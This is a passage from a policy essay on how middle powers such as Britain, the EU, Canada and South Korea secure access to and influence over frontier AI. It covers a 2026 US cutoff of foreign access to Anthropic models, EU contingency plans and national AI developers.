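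Pressure for a law has grown. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, a speaker cited the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, which had called the government's approach chronically insufficient and "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The MPs' November report recommends mandatory incident reporting, powers over access to models and a power to stop deployment. On 5 December the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, asked developers to let independent researchers examine models, including open-weight ones, before release. She contrasted AISI's £80 million a year with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion.

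The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected legislation the next day. He told the BBC that it "would be counterproductive" if Britain lost access to frontier models because of a legal step (quoted in Faisal, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, 2026). Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) describes his argument as also applying to mandatory testing, since companies might withhold products from a market that requires it.

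A duty to let officials test a model would burden developers far less than a law to slow development, though Reynolds is right that a smaller market has less to bargain with. The EU already requires evaluation, and GovAI found that developers were holding back fewer models from both the EU and Britain. A modest testing duty alone would probably not drive many companies away. Conflict with Washington is the larger danger. If British law had required testing before release in September 2026, American developers would have had to choose between following that law and following the White House, and would probably have delayed their British launches.

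Holding back from regulation did not secure access either, since AISI lost it while Britain had no frontier AI law. The government may still be right to avoid a quarrel, but it cannot count on getting anything in return.

Ministers are now putting international agreement first. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that domestic legislation is to come afterwards, although Burnham has kept the option of acting sooner. Waiting for an agreement avoids the problem of acting alone, but the wait could last indefinitely because any large member can delay the talks.

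Meanwhile, the government may get some of the same powers through another bill. In October it proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it, AISI would be in a stronger position when it asks for access. But British officials cannot easily inspect a company's San Francisco office against its wishes. Their real sanction would be to restrict the company's business in Britain, which Reynolds wants to avoid.

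### A technology deal with Washington

Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding framework for joint work on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, in September 2025. American companies such as Microsoft and Google announced much of the £31 billion of investment in Britain that accompanied the deal.

In December 2025 the US suspended the deal because it was unhappy with the wider trade talks, including the UK's positions on digital rules and food standards. The UK government still listed the deal among its achievements in June 2026, but credited it with the investment and did not mention any joint research.

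The suspension suggests that Britain may not get reliable cooperation in exchange for regulating AI lightly. The government had already delayed its AI bill, but Washington still used the technology deal to seek concessions on other subjects. The promised data centres are more likely to survive because the companies have commercial reasons to build them. However, many will belong to American companies, which have to follow American law.

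### DeepMind is in London but belongs to Google

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in King's Cross, London. Clifford listed it first among the city's leading frontier AI companies, which he counted as one of the strengths that made his plan plausible. The government's June 2026 update more carefully groups DeepMind with Anthropic and Meta as companies with a presence in King's Cross, "alongside home-grown British companies" such as Wayve, which makes self-driving software.

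Since Google bought DeepMind in 2014, executives in California have been able to decide which models it trains, where it runs them and who may use them. Most of the profits go to Alphabet's shareholders. The US government can put legal or political pressure on the whole group, including DeepMind in London. According to Butcher, DeepMind was one of the developers whose unreleased models British testers regained access to in October 2026, though other reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic. If Butcher is right, British officials had needed the US government's consent to see models from a company based in London.

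Since January 2022, the National Security and Investment Act has let ministers block takeovers of AI companies or attach conditions to them, so Britain could now prevent a sale like DeepMind's to Google. But the laboratory would still have to pay for its compute. Google bought DeepMind before frontier training became so expensive, and has funded it ever since. If ministers blocked such a sale today, they would need to find another investor willing to spend billions, or the laboratory would fall behind.

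Britain gets some benefits from having DeepMind in London. The company employs highly paid researchers who pay British taxes, and some of them leave to start companies nearby. David Silver, who led some of DeepMind's best-known research, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. AISI has also recruited from DeepMind, which is probably easier because candidates do not have to move abroad.

Having a laboratory in Britain could also give Parliament some leverage that does not depend on the size of the British market. The MPs' report identifies weak controls on training and on how companies use models internally before release. A British law on those activities would apply to work done in King's Cross even if Alphabet never sold the resulting model in Britain. Alphabet could move the work to California, but it keeps a London laboratory to employ researchers there, and it would probably lose some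 of them.

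## What happened when the United States cut off foreign access to frontier models?

In June 2026, a US order took Anthropic's newest models away from everyone who used them. The White House request that kept new models from British testers that autumn affected only one government laboratory. The June order is the best evidence so far of what a country can do when it loses access to frontier AI.

### Eighteen days in June

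On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only members of Project Glasswing could use it. Anthropic had set up this group so that selected companies and public bodies could find and fix flaws in their software. An earlier version, Mythos Preview, had already found thousands of such flaws.

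Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the order as apparently the first export control on particular AI models, since earlier ones had covered chips and other hardware. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept working.

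On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

### The reasons each side gave

The government cited national security and feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards, or "jailbreak" them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials gave no details in their letter. The company answered that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a commercial product, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

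Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the test on other models. Weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit code.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order kept foreigners from doing something they could do with a Chinese model. The government's better argument was about future jailbreaks. Fable has the same underlying abilities as Mythos, restricted by safeguards, and Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a jailbreak that unlocked many of them.

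Anthropic and the US government were already quarrelling. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Outsiders can't tell how much this history contributed to the order.

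To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised American officials earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint research.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

The government treated OpenAI's next model less strictly. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. This was the first time Washington had asked an American developer to limit a model before launch. About 20 companies got the preview on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The government dropped its limits by 8 July, after CAISI, the Commerce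 Department's testing body, examined the model.

OpenAI wrote that it had agreed to the request but did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. It described its cooperation as voluntary, but a company deciding whether to refuse would have known what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

The table shows how long different groups went without these models in 2026. The last row is the autumn interruption in Britain, which *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says lasted 17 days.

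| Model | Who went without it | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | All customers | 12 June | 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Approved American organisations | 12 June | 26 June |
| Mythos 5 | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 12 June | September |
| GPT-5.6 | Everyone except about 20 companies | 26 June | 8 July |
| New models before release | Britain's AISI | 24 September | 11 October |

ENISA waited longest for access. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order blocked it within days (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). By the time ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not get. Some early testers kept their access to Mythos Preview, which the order did not name. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos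 still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) identifies two of them as Dragos and Cisco, both American companies.

### How allies responded

Canada's government had also gained access to Mythos only that month. Rieger (2026) reports in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* that Canadian commentators concluded that middle powers should get guarantees of access to foreign models and that relying on American technology is risky. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so Gomez had a commercial reason to want customers to agree.

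At the G7 summit in June, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries access to the most advanced models. Britain was in a better position than most allies because AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. British officials became more worried in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. In public, however, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and pointed out that it had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

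The European Commission published the most detailed response on 7 July, a week after the controls ended. Member states had been asking for a plan since Mythos appeared in April, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy thinks the June order added urgency.

### The Commission's July plan

The main proposal in the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a "blueprint" for access to AI with advanced hacking abilities. It will suggest how developers could decide which European ministries, power companies, security firms and researchers may use such a model, and how to prevent misuse. The Commission and ENISA are due to finish it by the end of 2026. They also intend to set out what the EU would do if a developer or a foreign government withdrew access, and the Commission will consider buying access jointly with member states.

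The plan has no legal force, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*, so developers do not have to follow it. Henna Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission would focus on enforcing existing rules. A common set of criteria could still save months of negotiation, since ENISA's talks with Anthropic had dragged on before and after the order. But such criteria would not have preserved ENISA's access in June, because the US government would not allow it, even though Anthropic was willing to provide it.

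The contingency measures are more promising because they don't depend on American consent. A grid operator could decide in advance which older or open-weight model it would switch to, and test it on realistic copies of its systems. The Commission wants ENISA and the EU's Joint Research Centre to offer a secure platform for such tests by the end of the year. It also urges organisations to start looking for flaws, using the open models they already have.

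The plan also aims to build frontier AI in Europe in the longer term, partly through the project that became EFAI. The Commission estimates that this needs hundreds of billions of euros and that public money can cover only part of it, which fits Leicht's estimate. The sums it could identify were far smaller, including €200 million for AI in cybersecurity under two existing programmes and a €100 million pot that cyber and AI companies share with other defence technology companies.

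### Would rules or a domestic model have helped?

The AI Act doesn't require companies to sell in Europe, and a law that did would probably not have kept Fable available there. An American company would have had to disobey either the EU or its own government, and it would almost certainly have disobeyed the EU.

A large market might still help indirectly, because a developer that loses European customers has a reason to lobby Washington to get them back. The June order is a poor test of this, since Anthropic lost its American customers as well. But the government restored Mythos to Americans alone as soon as it could, and ENISA waited until September. If Anthropic had been able to sort Fable's users by nationality, foreigners might have waited longer for that model too. Better identity checks would make a future ban on foreigners easier to maintain, because fewer Americans would have a reason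 to complain.

The order also looks like a faster version of the Brussels effect. Within three weeks, the US government had obtained a filter that applies to Fable's users everywhere, along with promises of early testing and prompt warnings that resemble parts of the EU's code of practice. It could do this because the company was under its jurisdiction and it was prepared to stop the company's sales. The EU has the same power over Mistral, but much less reason to use it.

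A domestic model would have helped only with tasks it could do at least as well as the models still available. For most office work and programming, Europeans could keep using Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or a Chinese open-weight model. Mistral's models are probably worse than all of these, so a company that lost access to Fable had little reason to switch to Mistral for quality alone. Mistral's models would matter much more if an order covered every American model.

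Frontier models had a much larger advantage in finding and exploiting software flaws. In April the AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a network, which it managed in three of ten attempts. AISI also found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on such tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Mythos Preview was only two months old in June, so a European agency that fell back on an open model would probably have been limited to what closed models could do before Mythos. A European developer further behind could not have filled that gap either, and one at the frontier would have needed the money that the Commission did not have.

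### How much was lost?

The cut-off changed very little for ordinary users. Fable had been on sale for three days, so few businesses can have come to rely on it, and the models they had used the week before still worked. If Fable would have made a software company's engineers 5% more productive than Opus 4.8 did, then going without it for eighteen days, about a twentieth of a year, lost the company roughly 0.25% of a year's engineering work. Europeans had waited much longer for the web version of Claude 3 Opus. A permanent cut-off would do more harm, because the loss would recur every year and grow as newer models improved.

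The loss to European cyber defence was probably larger, though it is hard to quantify. ENISA went without Mythos 5 for almost three months, not 18 days. Europeans still benefited somewhat from American organisations' access, since when Cisco fixes a flaw in its equipment, customers in Lyon get the fix too. But nobody in Glasswing had much reason to look for flaws in, for instance, the software that runs a German land registry.

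Customers may also have lost confidence in American suppliers. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes a manager at the software security company Black Duck, who described a "chilling effect" and said security leaders are now wary of models that can disappear from the market. This is plausible, but one vendor's impression is weak evidence, and Anthropic's revenue still grew the following quarter.

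### A warning or a short quarrel?

There are fairly good reasons to treat the June cutoff as a short quarrel. The dispute concerned one company with unusually bad relations with the Pentagon, and a technical fix settled it. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding from the first day. The government also had reasons not to prolong the dispute. The head of a British security firm told ITPro that the United States could not risk restricting its own defenders while Chinese companies were launching similar systems. On this view, a middle power that built a domestic model because of the cutoff would be spending billions to avoid an inconvenience.

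The British defence think tank RUSI takes the more worried view in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, which connects the June order with an executive order that President Trump had signed ten days earlier. Under the earlier order, developers would voluntarily show their most advanced models to the US government before any other trusted partner, and a classified threshold would determine which models count. RUSI concludes that decisions about who may use frontier AI are moving from open politics into national security. Chatham House is more troubled that neither allies nor investors could predict what Washington would do next.

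American policy since June supports the worried view more, at least for models useful in cyberattacks. In August the administration worked with technology companies on a security review of new models before release, but did not say when it would publish the details. The same month, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partners they admit to their restricted programmes. The White House called participation voluntary. The request concerning AISI followed in September. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute had already called Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come", and thought it unserious to plan British AI strategy around AISI for more than two more years.

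McBride's forecast looked weaker in October, when Washington gave way on AISI's access. Foreign access to public models has also returned within three weeks each time, so a French bank can reasonably expect to keep buying good American AI. But a cyber defence agency needs the strongest models soon after they appear. It can no longer assume that an agreement with the developer is enough, and a guarantee from Washington would be worth more.

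The American review may also push some foreign buyers towards other suppliers. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the review covers only closed models. Ministries that don't want to depend on American approval for a model's release therefore have another reason to choose open-weight models, the best of which are currently Chinese.

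## Does having a national AI developer help a country shape the rules?

When the United States cut off foreign access in June, the countries affected had little to trade for a promise that it would not happen again. Supporters of national AI developers think having one would give a country more to bargain with. They expect it to earn the country a "seat at the table", meaning a real say when governments and leading companies decide how to build and share frontier AI. Critics expect that a government protecting its own developer will ask for weaker rules.

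### From a developer to a seat at the table

A company that trains its own models employs people who know what a training run involves, which safety claims are plausible and what a proposed test would cost. Officials can ask these people for advice or hire them. Chatham House argues, more modestly, that middle powers working on frontier AI in a few chosen areas can better understand its risks and prepare for disruption.

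A domestic developer also gives the government a fallback if talks fail. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former British official who had once helped decide against funding a "BritGPT", makes a strong case for this. State-backed laboratories would build open models good enough to use in an emergency, without trying to beat the American leaders. These models would strengthen negotiators and limit what American companies could charge.

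Finally, the country could offer to share research, hold its own company to a common safety standard, or agree not to release a dangerous model if others do the same. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a council of the United States and China would be in charge at first and could later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". A country whose developer could soon build superintelligence would probably qualify, because the treaty would fail without it.

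### How far behind is too far?

Of the benefits of having a national developer, technical knowledge lasts best when the developer falls behind. Engineers who trained a model about as good as last year's best still understand most of what matters about training and testing. But a government can get this knowledge more cheaply from a public testing body such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which has also had access to unreleased American models that leading companies are unlikely to show a competitor.

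The value of a fallback depends on what else is available. A government negotiating for access should give up no more than

*value of the frontier model − value of the best alternative.*

Suppose a frontier model is worth €100 million a year to a country's ministries, a free Chinese open-weight model €80 million, and a domestic model €75 million. The government should concede at most €20 million a year for access to the frontier model, and this limit would be the same if the domestic developer closed. If the domestic model improved until it was worth €85 million, the limit would fall to €15 million. The domestic model matters far more if the ministries cannot use the Chinese one for security reasons, because even at its original value of €75 million it lowers the limit from €100 million to €25 million.

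*Against Comparative Advantage* relies mostly on this last case. It warns that Chinese models might contain hidden backdoors and that companies may stop releasing open models as costs rise. Both worries are reasonable, but the essay recommends a domestic fallback for fields where small differences in capability matter, such as national security. A model behind the frontier is a poor substitute in those fields.

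The essay also compares sceptics to the World Bank, which advised South Korea in 1969 to make machinery instead of steel. By 1981 the Bank was calling the Korean steelmaker POSCO the most efficient in the world. The comparison is a useful warning against dismissing a country's chances, but a frontier model is out of date within months, whereas a steel mill stays useful for decades and POSCO's rivals were changing their methods slowly enough for it to catch up.

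When a national AI developer falls behind, it loses its value as a bargaining chip before it loses its other uses. Washington has no reason to make concessions for a model worse than those its own companies sell, and a promise not to build a dangerous model means little from a company that could not build one. Leicht calls any strategy of independence that stops short of competing at the frontier "sovereignty theatre". That is about right for bargaining over the rules but too harsh on fallbacks, since a weaker domestic model can still keep a tax office running if foreign models become unavailable.

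### France, Germany and Italy in 2023

Critics of national champions usually point to the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to regulate all foundation models, roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models. That month more than 150 executives signed an open letter against the draft. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral and owned part of it, helped organise the letter. As a minister in 2022 he had called for more regulation. By October 2023 he was warning that the Act could "kill" Mistral, according to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*.

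Mistral and its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha, had unusually good access to policymakers for such small companies. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that Mistral met the head of the European Commission's digital department little more than two months after the company was founded. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Both companies wanted the EU AI Act to regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models.

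In November the French, German and Italian governments circulated a paper that took much the same position. The table compares their proposals, as reported by TIME and in Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*, with the final law.

| | The three governments' paper | The final law |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for models | Self-regulation through codes of conduct | Binding duties, with a code as one way to show compliance |
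| Stricter tier for the most capable models | Opposed | Included |
| Information from developers | Published data sheets on tests, bias and intended uses | Documentation for regulators and customers, and a public summary of training content |
| Penalties | None at first, possibly later for repeated breaches | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission at first moved towards the three governments' position and suggested a non-binding code for the most powerful models. Members of Parliament objected, and negotiators restored binding duties in their December deal. The governments lost on the main point, because Article 55 of the final law kept binding duties for the riskiest models.

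The three governments won some concessions. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that negotiators deleted most of the binding obligations Parliament had proposed, including checks on fundamental rights. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) attributes the law's exceptions for open-source models largely to their pressure. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable". At the time, GPT-4 was reportedly the only model above the threshold for the stricter duties. Many more models have crossed it since, so the law is now tougher than it looked when critics said the companies had won.

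It is harder to say how much of this the national champions caused. Ministers certainly had them in mind. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, told an Aleph Alpha press conference that "if Europe has the best regulation but no European companies, we haven't won much." But Britain, whose leading laboratory belonged to Google, was also declining to regulate AI that November for fear of harming innovation. France and Germany might therefore have resisted some of the rules even without Mistral or Aleph Alpha.

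A small European company could still make the case more persuasively than Google or Microsoft. Corporate Europe Observatory cites the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who reported that American lobbying eased towards the end of the talks because Mistral was doing the "dirty work". In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Corporate Europe Observatory treats the partnership as suspicious, but it does not show that the companies had coordinated their lobbying. The episode illustrates how a government that weakens a rule for its own developers can also help foreign ones, because the rule has to cover both.

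### The letter of July 2025

On 3 July 2025, just before the duties for general-purpose models took effect, 46 executives of European companies tried again, asking the Commission for a two-year pause. They included the heads or senior managers of Mistral, Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the chip-machine maker ASML. AFP's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) quotes their complaint that the rules endangered "the development of European champions" and the ability of other industries to use AI.

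The company bosses wanted the pause to cover both the duties on general-purpose models, due in August 2025, and those on high-risk systems, due a year later. heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, would consider a delay only if the code of practice was not ready in time. The code was ready in time, Mistral signed it, and the duties on general-purpose models began on schedule.

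The companies eventually got a delay to the rules for high-risk systems, through the Digital Omnibus. If the letter had any influence, it probably came more from the manufacturers of aircraft and cars than from the AI laboratory, because they employ far more people and can argue that a rule affects factories across the continent.

Mistral's behaviour also suggests that a national champion may lobby to weaken a draft law and still comply once it passes, particularly if customers pay the company partly for being European and trustworthy. The main danger to regulation therefore comes while legislators are writing or revising it.

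### Canada buys into Cohere

Canada tried to regulate AI before it invested heavily in a national developer. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, would have imposed duties on "high-impact" systems but left the definition of that term to later regulations. ChatGPT was released a few months later, and in late 2023 the government tried to extend the bill to general-purpose systems. Critics said the bill was vague and that ministers had consulted too few people. It still had not passed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

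The Council on Foreign Relations describes the strategy that replaced the bill as a combination of Canadian-controlled computing power and companies, narrower laws against particular harms, and coalitions with other countries on specific issues. Critics object that the new strategy is largely voluntary. The bill had enough problems of its own that it is unclear whether having a national AI developer helped defeat it. But the government now has less law to apply to frontier developers and more money at stake in one of them.

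On 29 October 2026, Mark Carney announced that the Canadian government would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*). The government will pay in stages and receive shares in return. According to *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), Cohere has agreed to keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there by 2030 and commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure in the country.

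Cohere also agreed to keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The published list of promises does not require it to submit models for testing before release, which would have been an easy condition to add. Most of the promises are about jobs and investment, so they do more to keep income in Canada than to influence how companies build AI.

Private investors, including Nvidia, are also taking part in the funding round. Potter (2026) reports in *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* that the round could reach $7 billion, in which case the government would provide less than a quarter. Even that amount would pay for only about a year of compute at a tenth of OpenAI's spending. Cohere sells secure systems to businesses and governments, which it can do well without being at the frontier.

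Abroad, Canada has mainly gained a commercial ally. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026) reports that the two companies signed a merger agreement in September, which still needs regulators' approval. Cohere will have a base in Germany, and the German Schwarz Group is investing in it. For Germany, the merger shows how quickly a national champion's ownership can change. Less than three years after the German government resisted rules partly on Aleph Alpha's behalf, Aleph Alpha agreed to join a Canadian company.

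Having Cohere has not visibly given Canada more say over American developers. When the United States cut off Mythos in June, Canada lost access along with everyone else. Canada's best claim to have shaped the rules for frontier AI is Yoshua Bengio's work on the EU's code, and governments listened to him because of his scientific reputation.

### South Korea's competition and its AI law

South Korea has an AI law and a much more elaborate programme for building models. In June 2025 its science ministry launched a competition to build a national foundation model that performs at least 95% as well as the world's leading models. It chose five teams and planned to narrow them to two in stages (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The ministry hoped that competing for scarce chips would push the teams to improve quickly.

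In the second round, which ended in August 2026, benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert judgement for 35 and users' ratings for 25. A panel of 185 members of the public awarded 10 of the 25 user points. The three remaining teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, will share about 120 billion won ($90 million) of computing time over six months, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026). That is about $30 million each, less than a sixth of the cost of the mid-range training run described earlier.

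The start-up Motif Technologies came last, though its model scored highest of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent benchmark. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, gives the scores as 47 for Motif, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The ministry said that Motif's model was technically strong but less usable, which is a defensible reason to prefer another model for offices and factories. But none of the survivors reached 80% of Motif's score, so on this measure they were far below 95% of the world's best.

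By late September the government was questioning its plan. It will finish the competition, with two winners due in February 2027, and start a separate frontier programme in March. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that the programme has a budget of 4.7 trillion won, including 3.9 trillion for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips. Companies must match the government's investment. The government aims to compete with the leading Chinese open models. This is more realistic than matching the leading American ones, which would require about 3 million chips under Leicht's proposal.

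The new programme may make the old one pointless. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model if it succeeds. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, says the two will serve different needs, with the frontier model used for hard problems and cybersecurity and the others for industry and public services (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The competition has at least trained engineers, who can move to the new project. But its target was set as a share of the leading models' performance, so it was bound to rise as they improved, and the ministry seems to have expected slower progress.

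South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the government little power to punish a large developer. Fines are capped at 30 million won (about $22,000), and the ministry promised not to impose any for at least a year. The law was lenient from the start, so there was little left to soften for the competition's winners.

Legislators have since proposed both loosening and tightening the rules. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes nine amendments filed between late June and early August 2026. One would drop the duty to label images when AI has only helped with simple edits such as colour correction. Another would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security. A third would make companies set limits in advance on what AI agents may do. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that in November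 the national AI strategy committee decided that the government should amend existing laws before writing new ones, except in defence.

South Korea is a partial counterexample to the fear that national champions always weaken regulation, because its politicians are funding AI developers and proposing tougher safety rules in the same year. A better test will be whether these proposals become law, particularly once the state owns part of a company that would have to obey them.

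Neither the law nor the competition has visibly changed what foreign developers do. South Korea's biggest contribution to international rules came earlier, in May 2024, when it co-hosted the Seoul summit at which leading companies promised to write safety frameworks. The Korean companies Naver and Samsung also made the promise, and having a serious AI industry may have helped South Korea become a host. But the promises that mattered most came from American companies, and South Korea secured them by co-hosting the summit, a year before it began paying for national models.

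### Would another frontier developer make AI safer?

A middle power that did reach the frontier would both harm and help safety. Its company would compete for the leaders' customers, which would give each developer less time to test a model before a rival released one. But its government would gain authority over a frontier developer. It could demand tests during training and before the company used a model internally, the stages at which the EU has the least power over foreign companies. It could also offer to hold its company back if others did the same.

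Politicians elsewhere might also use the newcomer as an excuse to oppose a moratorium. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes how the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a moratorium on superintelligence would not work, citing Alibaba's announcement of more than $53 billion of investment and a roadmap to superintelligence. Opponents of a moratorium could use Alibaba's plans even though the company was not in the lead. A European or Korean project would probably alarm Washington less than a Chinese one, so this effect should be smaller.

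The same paper compares what countries gain from racing and from a moratorium, depending on their capacity, the size of the winner's advantage and how uncertain they are. The comparison suggests that building a frontier developer could make a cautious government less cautious. A country with little capacity would probably lose a race, so it has good reason to support a moratorium. Spending $500 billion to catch up would improve its chances and weaken that reason. The government would also have to consider the developer's investors and employees, and its own stake in the company. In 2023, France and Germany argued for lighter rules on behalf of much smaller companies.

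Both effects are small for the developers that middle powers have today. A company a year behind the leaders takes few customers from them and gives its government little influence over them. As the company catches up, both the commercial pressure on the leaders and the government's influence increase, so a government cannot easily have one without the other. A non-profit laboratory that sold nothing would add less commercial pressure, but it would need another source of funding for its compute.

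Open releases are an exception, because even a follower can spread dangerous capabilities by publishing its model's weights. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that national laboratories should advance the best open models. In the British hacking tests, the best open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. If a European laboratory halved that delay, companies and ministries would have two to three and a half months less to fix flaws before anyone could download a model able to exploit them. They would also have a better open model for finding the flaws, but attackers can often move faster than a hospital can update its software. A national laboratory could reduce this risk by testing each model before release and keeping the most dangerous ones closed, though closed models would be less useful to other countries that need a fallback.

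### Policies that help with either route

Some policies are useful whether a government mainly regulates or mainly builds, so it can fund them before settling this argument. Public testing capacity is the best example. A regulator needs staff who can tell whether a developer's safety report is any good, and a small national developer needs expert testers it cannot afford to employ. The same staff can measure how much worse a public service would get if it switched to a domestic or open model. C$1.6 billion would pay for a body the size of Britain's AI Security Institute for roughly a decade.

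Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had the power to act on their findings. Giving such a body a legal right to see models and report dangerous ones to a regulator would cost little, though foreign developers might object. The body should also be independent of the ministry that funds the national AI developer, or its staff may hesitate to publish a bad result.

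Governments can also set conditions when they buy AI. A health ministry could require independent test results, prompt notice of serious incidents, and data stored in a form that lets it switch suppliers. Foreign developers would have a commercial reason to comply, and a domestic developer that met the conditions would gain customers. The ministry would not need a new AI law to do this, though it would have to follow procurement and trade rules. One ministry's contract is too small to change how OpenAI trains a model, but several governments would have more influence if they used the same conditions.

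South Korea has parts of such a policy. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that since July public bodies have had to give priority consideration to AI products and services. One of the summer's amendments would make public bodies check an AI system's security before using it and control which of their other systems it can reach. Together, these rules would create demand for AI and reward suppliers that take security seriously. But the benefit disappears if officials waive the checks for a national champion, and they will be tempted to when its model lags behind its rivals.

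Public investment can carry conditions too. Canada will pay Cohere in stages and check its progress on jobs and infrastructure. The government could make later payments depend on Cohere giving the Canadian AI Safety Institute each new model before release, with enough time to test it. This condition would not bind any American company, but it would give Canadian testers experience. Canada could also ask foreign developers for the same access it required of Cohere.

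## Are there stronger bargaining positions than either?

A foreign developer will let Canadian officials test its models only if it would lose something by refusing. A large market can give a country this leverage, and so in principle can a good domestic model, but some countries have other things that American AI companies need. They may make a part that nobody else can make, or have spare electricity, building sites and industrial data. A country can also try to gain from AI by using it sooner and better than others, or it can combine its assets with those of its allies.

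### ASML's machines

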